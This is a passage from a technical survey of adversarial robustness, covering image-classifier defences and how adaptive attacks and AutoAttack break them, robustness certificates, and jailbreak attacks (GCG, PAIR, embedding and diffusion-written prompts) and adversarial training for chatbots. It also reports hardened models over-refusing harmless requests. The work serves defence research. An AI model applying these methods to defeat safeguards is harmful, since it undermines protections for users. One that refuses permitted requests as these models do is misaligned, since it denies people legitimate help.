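Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view of compute with a simpler method in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether to add a million synthetic images. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute grew roughly as compute to the power 0.01. Using 100 times as much compute therefore multiplies accuracy by about 1.05, which would raise it from 73.7% to 77%. Bartoldson's formula gives 78% for the same increase. The two formulas diverge only at much larger amounts of compute, because a power law has no ceiling. Accuracy grew considerably faster with compute when the training set included synthetic images.

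Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published network with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but got 59.92% even after carefully checking their code and settings. That 3.7-point gap is about as large as the gain predicted in either study from a hundredfold increase in computation. They trained each configuration only once, so their own figures also include some random variation that they didn't measure.

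Scaling up has helped more on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the best robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 59.6% to 71.0%, using about 12 times the computation of the previous best. Their network had a billion weights, five times as many as its predecessor, and trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Most of the training used reduced-size images and attacks of one or two steps, followed by a short final stage with larger images and three steps. Using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

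Wang and colleagues separated the effects of data and model size in some of their smaller runs. Replacing ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures with a 13-million-picture superset, for the same amount of training, raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 54.7% to 56.1%. A larger network added only 0.2 points on the small set but 2.2 on the large one, so the extra size helped much only when there was enough data to use it. They saw no sign of a plateau. Their results probably differ from those on CIFAR-10 because they added many new photographs, while the CIFAR-10 generators could only rework the same 50,000.

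### Data and compute without adversarial training

All these gains came from adversarial training on the extra data. Ordinary training on huge datasets does much less. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 pretrained vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often a change to a correctly classified image made the model get it wrong. Ten times as much data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, but the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Once they accounted for model size, ten times as much data was associated with a reduction of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many weights.

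Careful selection of the training pictures seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million curated pictures and had a failure rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as much data roughly matched it. But the 36 models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that curation was the cause.

These tests were also much milder than the ones on RobustBench. They used colour shifts, overlaid patterns, image corruptions and artistic renderings, and none used gradients to find a model's weak points. The advantage of larger models may not carry over to gradient-based attacks.

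Models can also use extra computation when answering, rather than in training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take both pictures and text. Against a strong attack, a model with only light adversarial training gained little robustness from extra computation per answer. When the attack budget was reduced to 16/255, that model gained noticeably, and so did models with no adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that extra computation helps only when the attacked picture still resembles what the model saw in training, and that adversarial training widens the range of pictures that do.

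## Testing whether a defence holds

RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 score of 73.71% means that a fixed set of attacks failed on 73.71% of the test pictures. The score is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because some of those pictures may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed. A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, but an attack may fail either because the network is robust or only because the attack was poor. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a tester can usually say only that a specific attack found no adversarial example.

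### How defences hide their gradients

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the slope of the loss. If a defence makes that slope useless, PGD fails, even though adversarial examples may be as common as before. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of 5 and the runner-up a score of 3, which translate into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any picture, so it remains exactly as vulnerable. But the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using single-precision numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

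Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. An attack on the usual loss lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but an attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can hide its gradients, and a way around each.

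- Shattered gradients come from steps with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but substitutes a smooth approximation of the step when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the picture or the network at random on each run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that feed a network's output back into it many times. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the whole chain.

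Athalye and his co-authors then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The attack used in training had been too weak, so the network had learned to withstand only that attack. The developers could have suspected this from their own results, because adversarial examples made on a different network had lowered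 accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full access had lowered it only to 80%.

An attacker with more information or more freedom should never do worse, so several results suggest that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
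- A larger ε doesn't increase the success rate.
- Even with unlimited ε, some attacks fail.

A defence can still hide its gradients without showing any of these signs.

The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The other came with a claim of only about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training scores over 70%. Two years later, Croce and Hein lowered the estimate of PGD training's robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 from 47.04% to 44.04%. Accuracy figures for adversarial training have needed corrections of a few percentage points, while many other defences have turned out to give almost no protection.

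### When adaptive tests are too weak

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Hardly any developers of defences tried one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of a comparable undefended network.

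The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the developers' failed ones, usually plain gradient steps on a better loss. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded, so even the input with the highest loss might not have been mislabelled. Several had also combined their defence with adversarial training but used a weak attack for the training, and the result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

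Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they did report every defence they had selected. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein automated as much of the testing as they could. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the result doesn't depend on how hard a developer tried to tune them.

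- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual loss, with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss. It divides the gap between the correct label's score and a wrong label's score by the spread among the highest scores, so multiplying every score by 100 changes nothing. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
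- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and also aims at nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Running different kinds of attack was essential. On one network, APGD-CE alone left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD-DLR reduced it to zero.

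Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It became the standard test, and Bunzel describes RobustBench, which uses it, as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. RobustBench also marks models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, and records each model's lowest score under any known attack. For the CIFAR-10 defences below, that score is much lower than the score under AutoAttack. Three of these defences modify a network that someone else already trained adversarially.

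| Defence | Original network | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | – | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features. The attack that lowered its scores used a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done. The neural-ODE defence passes the picture's features through a differential equation designed to settle into a stable state. Adversarial examples made for the original network helped to defeat it. Under AutoAttack, these additions had seemed to raise scores by 1 to 5 points. After the tailored attacks, all three modified networks scored lower than the originals. The originals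 have faced fewer tailored attacks, so the additions may not do harm, but no evidence remains that they help.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive, and the developers intended this to make gradients useless. They reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Among the attacks in AutoAttack, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks, and FAB didn't cause any new misclassifications. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and another run of APGD-CE then lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defence to 0.16%.

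Even an accurate score is only an average over pictures. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) looked for a network's weakest points by planting wrong labels on 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, all close to the boundary between two labels. After PGD training, the network gave the planted label to 67% of these pictures. Changes of at most 8/255 restored the original label for 91% of the pictures in that 67%, while a comparable attack on ordinary pictures succeeded 37% of the time.

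The method itself causes part of this difference, because the attack moves a planted picture back towards the label that similar pictures have. The comparison between defences is more informative. A network trained with TRADES had nearly the same robust accuracy as the PGD-trained one (49.8% against 51.3%), but the attack restored only 64% of its planted pictures.

### The same mistakes with language models

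*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks that defeated twelve language-model defences. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences relied on training against a fixed set of attacks, and the protection did not generalise to new ones.

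Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a defence against a list of known attacks shows little beyond whether it stops those attacks, since a real attacker can study the finished defence and respond to it. They recommend that testers allow the attacker more than a small amount of computation and include skilled people, who still regularly succeed where automatic attacks on language models fail. With images, though, simple programs beat defences far more reliably than people do. Testers should also check successful attacks by hand, since an automatic judge can be wrong.

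### A checklist for testing a defence

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. They draw mainly on advice from Athalye, Tramèr, Nasr and their co-authors, and on the longer checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

1. Finish the defence, then state a claim that someone could refute. An example is "90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full access".
2. Measure clean accuracy. If the defence can refuse to answer, also count how many unaltered inputs it refuses.
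3. Run the attack on a similar network without the defence. If it doesn't succeed nearly every time, the attack code probably has a mistake.
4. Run a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
5. Raise ε step by step until it is unlimited. With brightness from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can get at most 10% right. A budget of 1 lets the attacker substitute any picture at all, and accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack isn't working.
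6. Give the attack more computation. Double the number of steps and add restarts until the success rate stops rising.
7. Try attacks that ought to be weaker, such as 10,000 random changes per input, a search without gradients, and adversarial examples made on a similar network. If they often succeed where the gradient attack fails, suspect hidden gradients.
8. Design an attack for this defence. Find the component that stops the standard attacks, then approximate it or change the loss. Start with the simplest attack that might work, and attack the whole system.
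9. Count an input as robust only if every attack failed on it. Suppose two attacks each defeat 40% of inputs. If they defeat different ones, robust accuracy is 20%, not 60%.
10. Release the code and weights, and ask people outside the team to break the defence. After any change to it, test again with attacks designed for the new version.

The check with unlimited ε also works for a reward model. If the attack can replace the rejected response with any text, including the response that annotators preferred, it should be able to reach the preferred response's score. If it can't, the search is flawed.

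Outside testers matter because developers want their defence to survive, and they can't tell from a failed attack alone whether the defence is good or the attack has a bug. Releasing the defence's code saves testers a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that, for the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding defences took five times as long as attacking them.

No checklist can establish that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could satisfy every item on their checklist and still be useless, and that PGD training, one of the strongest defences they knew, doesn't satisfy all the items.

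### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. RobustBench lists a 2020 network with 32.24% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. This certainty came at the expense of accuracy on unaltered inputs, which is only 44.73%.

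That network's training relied partly on interval bound propagation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places this technique at the core of all the leading recent certified training methods. It tracks a range of possible values through the network instead of a single number. Suppose one input value can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, another from 0.4 to 0.6, and a layer computes twice the first minus the second. The result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If the correct label's lowest possible final score exceeds every other label's highest possible score, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer.

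Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are too wide, because it ignores how values depend on each other. If a layer subtracts a value between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself, the answer is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so developers have to train a network specially to keep its ranges narrow.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large. To classify a picture, it makes many copies, adds independent random noise to each one, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and his co-authors proved that the answer cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm smaller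 than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

The proof identifies the classifier that would be easiest to attack, given these probabilities. With two labels, its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. If this classifier gives 99% of the noisy copies label A, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the picture 0.5 towards the boundary, 91% of the noisy copies still get label A. The share drops to one half only when the picture reaches the boundary. Any other classifier with the same probabilities is at least as hard to attack, so the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing the network's weights. Cohen and colleagues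 also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 covers a shift of 5 brightness steps in all 3,072 colour values, but not the usual budget of 8 steps. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the same radius doesn't cover a shift of even one step in all of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

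Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a cautious lower limit from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get label A, pA is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get label A, the radius rises only to 1.91. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict a cautious limit in one pass, which avoids running the classifier thousands of times for every picture.

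### Current certified accuracy

A Lipschitz certificate requires no sampling. A network has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. For a two-label classifier that chooses a label by the sign of a single score, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by K. A score of 0.4 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.4.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid K, but it is often too large to be useful. For example, thirty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give K ≈ 190,000. Developers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of such designs, which produce a certificate in a single pass through the network.

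Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion weights. The table shows results for some of their largest networks alongside the 2019 results for randomised smoothing. All radii are in ℓ2.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Radius | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 0.14 | 55.2% |
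| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 0.42 | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing was already well ahead in 2019, though its certificates are correct only with high probability and take far more computation. Adversarial training still gives higher scores, but these come from tests rather than certificates. By 2020, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 72.91% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 17 points above LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the smaller radius of 0.42.

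A certificate covers only one input, and a model may have no useful certificate for the next. When Jung and Szyller applied their planted labels to a smoothed classifier, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for the planted ones. They found no change that broke a certificate.

### Why certificates are hard to carry over to text

Adding a little normally distributed noise to a picture gives another picture, but words are discrete, so this noise can't be added to them directly. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore calls the standard noise ill-defined for text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that read both pictures and text, but its guarantee covers only changes to the picture.

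Random deletion can take the place of noise. Suppose a safety classifier reads many copies of a response, each keeping a random 10% of the words, and returns the most common verdict. If an attacker replaces k words, a copy contains none of them with probability 0.9ᵏ, and the verdict on such a copy cannot change. Replacing six words therefore affects at most 47% of the copies. If 99% of the copies originally got the verdict "harmful", at least 52% still do, so the classifier still returns "harmful". With seven replaced words, that majority is no longer guaranteed. The classifier also has to judge a response from a tenth of its words, which will often be impossible when a single "not" changes the meaning.

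Other certificates for text rest on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM alters random characters in a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a decay curve fitted to known attacks, so its guarantee depends on future attacks behaving similarly.

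An evaluator is easier to test than a chatbot because it returns a score or a verdict, and a program can easily check whether that has changed. But every certificate for text covers only a limited set of edits to a given response, and a policy in training can produce responses outside that set.

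## Adapting the method to language models

Gradient attacks on images don't apply directly to text, because words are discrete. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and uses a table to convert each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise the loss, but the changed numbers almost never match an entry in the table. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "cat" at (1.0, 0.2) and "dog" at (0.7, 0.9). A gradient step might move "cat" to (0.9, 0.3). No token has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest one gives "cat" again.

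An attacker can search over whole tokens instead, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill twenty positions. Swapping a single token can also change the meaning of the text.

### The loss for a chatbot

Most of this research aims to protect chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that these attacks needn't preserve the meaning of the original request, because the model should withhold a harmful answer whatever prompt leads to it.

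Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The attack changes the request to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The developer then adjusts the weights to minimise

−log p(refusal | attacked request) + log p(harmful answer | attacked request) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The last term is computed on ordinary conversations and keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. The middle term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 1 to 10⁻⁶, so training can keep reducing this probability after further reductions no longer matter. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) therefore almost switched off the first two terms once they fell below set values. Hu and colleagues got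 more robust models without these cut-offs, using a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary requests.

### Swapping tokens

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the first adversarial training method to make chatbots more robust to several kinds of attack. It uses an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to search for a string of tokens to add to the end of each harmful request. GCG uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps, then runs the model on each candidate, because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing one token with another.

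The search produces text that a real attacker could type, but it is slow. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per attacked example, compared with 10 of each for their own attack on embeddings. On one chip, a weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack, though R2D2's batches were four times as large. The search also covers only one narrow kind of attack.

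### Perturbing embeddings

Researchers first perturbed word embeddings to make models more accurate rather than more secure. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) improved results on several language-understanding benchmarks this way.

Xhonneux and colleagues used embedding attacks to defend chatbots, in a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). If E(x) is the list of embeddings for a request x, the attack uses ten gradient steps to approximate

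max over δ of log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

The perturbed embeddings go straight into the model, so the attack doesn't need to find words that match them. For models that score text, Tamber and colleagues perturb the embeddings in a single step that raises the ranking loss.

Embeddings have no natural unit like a brightness step, and their typical length differs between models. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set ε as a fraction of the model's average embedding length: 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for two smaller models. A larger ε made models more robust but less useful. Hu and colleagues did not limit the size of the perturbation and capped only the number of attack steps, which left one fewer setting to tune.

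### Perturbing hidden layers

A language model passes the embeddings through dozens of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, for every token. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations partway through. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the objective is

min over θ of the sum over examples of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

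In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. An attack on those layers might trigger a failure even if nobody has found an input that causes it.

The researchers chose which layer to perturb by trial and error, using layer 3 of 24 for a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 for Llama-2. Results depended heavily on this choice, and they had no principled way to set ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation. The text classifier, which flags descriptions of people being injured, is close to an evaluator. On human-written attacks, perturbing its hidden layer improved the balance of clean and robust performance only about 1% more than perturbing its embeddings did. In some text-generation runs, training on clean data while perturbing either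 the embeddings or the hidden layer made planted backdoors harder to remove.

Casper and colleagues let the attack push the model towards any wrong output. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) pushed it towards a specific harmful answer. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε, and only at the prompt's tokens. On Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that added both embedding and hidden-layer attacks. Adding these attacks to training cut GCG's success rate from 3.9% to 0.9%. For PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies, the rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Because they added both kinds of attack at once, the comparison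 doesn't isolate the hidden-layer attack's effect.

### Using another model as the attacker

A developer can also train a second language model to write the attacks. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer for harm. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write the kinds of prompt that succeeded. A trained attacker can write new prompts without a fresh search each time, and its prompts can be fluent. But it may keep repeating a few kinds of prompt that work, or learn to write prompts that lead the judge to score harmless answers as harmful.

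Xhonneux and colleagues note that several groups have trained attackers and used their prompts as a fixed training set. That set doesn't adapt as the target changes, so the developer would have to keep retraining the attacker alongside the target. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to attack reward models.

Hu and colleagues used an existing model as the attacker. Diffusion language models can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so the researchers gave one a harmful answer and had it fill in the prompt. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and then ran the embedding attack on those. They call the method distributional adversarial training (DAT).

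### Mixing paraphrases with embedding attacks

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines readable and unreadable attacks. In about half of the training batches, it paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request.

They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, on 40 harmful requests. The first five columns give the percentage of requests for which an attack got a harmful answer, and "any" also counts direct requests and two further attacks. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

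| Training | GCG | Paraphrase | PAIR | Human-written | Any | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Paraphrases and CAT, in separate batches | 10.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
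| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, the kind it trains on, but most paraphrases still worked. Training on paraphrases alone protected against paraphrases but left models vulnerable to GCG. MixAT did well against both for about $11 of computing, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Using GCG for a tenth of the training samples raised MixAT's cost to $80. When MixAT was applied to Llama-3-8B, generating all the attacks in advance against the original model raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%.

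Individual figures in this table are unreliable, because each request counts for 2.5 percentage points and the attacks are partly random. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. Xhonneux and colleagues reported PAIR success rates of 10% for CAT and 40% for R2D2, which reverses the ranking in the table. The low "any" scores for MixAT are more reliable, since they stayed low in repeated runs and on larger models.

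### Does robustness to unreadable attacks carry over to words?

CAT never trains the model on attacks written in words, so its value depends on robustness carrying over from embeddings to text. The results with GCG suggest that much of it does. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tested six chatbots on 100 harmful requests. CAT cut GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%. The perturbations seem to produce this robustness, because Xhonneux and colleagues found no gain when they ran the same kind of training without them. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. However, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all from versions of one small model.

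It isn't obvious why training on small changes to embeddings should make a model robust to whole-word swaps. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 lengths apart, while ε is at most 0.1, so the allowed perturbations don't normally reach another word.

Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation, which they proved for simplified language models that learn a linear rule from N worked examples in the prompt. If an attacker shifts M of the examples by up to ρ each, the model's expected error is at most a constant plus a multiple of

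(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σ values measure how much the embedding step stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε in training lowers this bound, so perturbing embeddings can protect against attacks on the input. But the theorem assumes that inputs are lists of numbers an attacker can shift slightly, so it does not cover replacing one word with another.

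Hu and colleagues found a large gap in the protection. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests, using attacks that included prompts written by a diffusion model. The table gives success rates in percent, and "any" also includes direct requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Diffusion-written | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
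| MixAT with some GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Training on embedding attacks protected the model against optimised strings and random edits, but hardly at all against fluent prompts unlike those in its training data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training requests. When they raised the number of diffusion-written prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. When they used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61%.

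DAT's advantage over CAT comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, the same kind of attack that produces DAT's training prompts. The harmful requests in the test were from a different collection, so the model hadn't simply memorised them. Still, the result doesn't show that DAT would withstand fluent prompts from another source.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, and hardened models do refuse many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly phrased as commands, and the model had learned to treat that phrasing as a sign of harm. It also answered a dangerous request when the wording was polite.

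Standard benchmarks can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Many leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and a model may refuse far more often when that formatting is present. Results also depend on which harmless requests are tested. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their hardened Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but when Dékány and colleagues ran XSTest on the released model, it answered only 63.6%, compared with 98.0% for the original. Larger models have the same problem. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT held the success rate of all attacks combined to 7.5%, but the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

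Answer quality can suffer as well. Fu and Wang had a language model compare each chatbot's answers with those of an older model. CAT reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 91% to 16%. They proposed adding a penalty that evens out the σ values. Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65% with the penalty and 37% with plain CAT, though the penalty version was slightly less robust. But they also gave the safety part of the loss a fifth of its usual weight, which alone could explain the improvement. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

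The amount of over-refusal is also hard to predict. Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed answered 88%, 74% and 63% of the XSTest requests, with the same overall robustness. A developer can therefore train several versions and keep the one that refuses least. The developer can also weaken the defence after training, because MixAT trains a small set of additions to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, scaling these additions to between half and full strength kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

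## What happens over repeated rounds of attack and retraining

After a developer hardens a model, someone usually soon finds an attack that the training missed. The developer retrains on that attack, and attackers start searching the new version for weaknesses. This cycle can end in a robust model or continue indefinitely.

### Why moving first is a disadvantage

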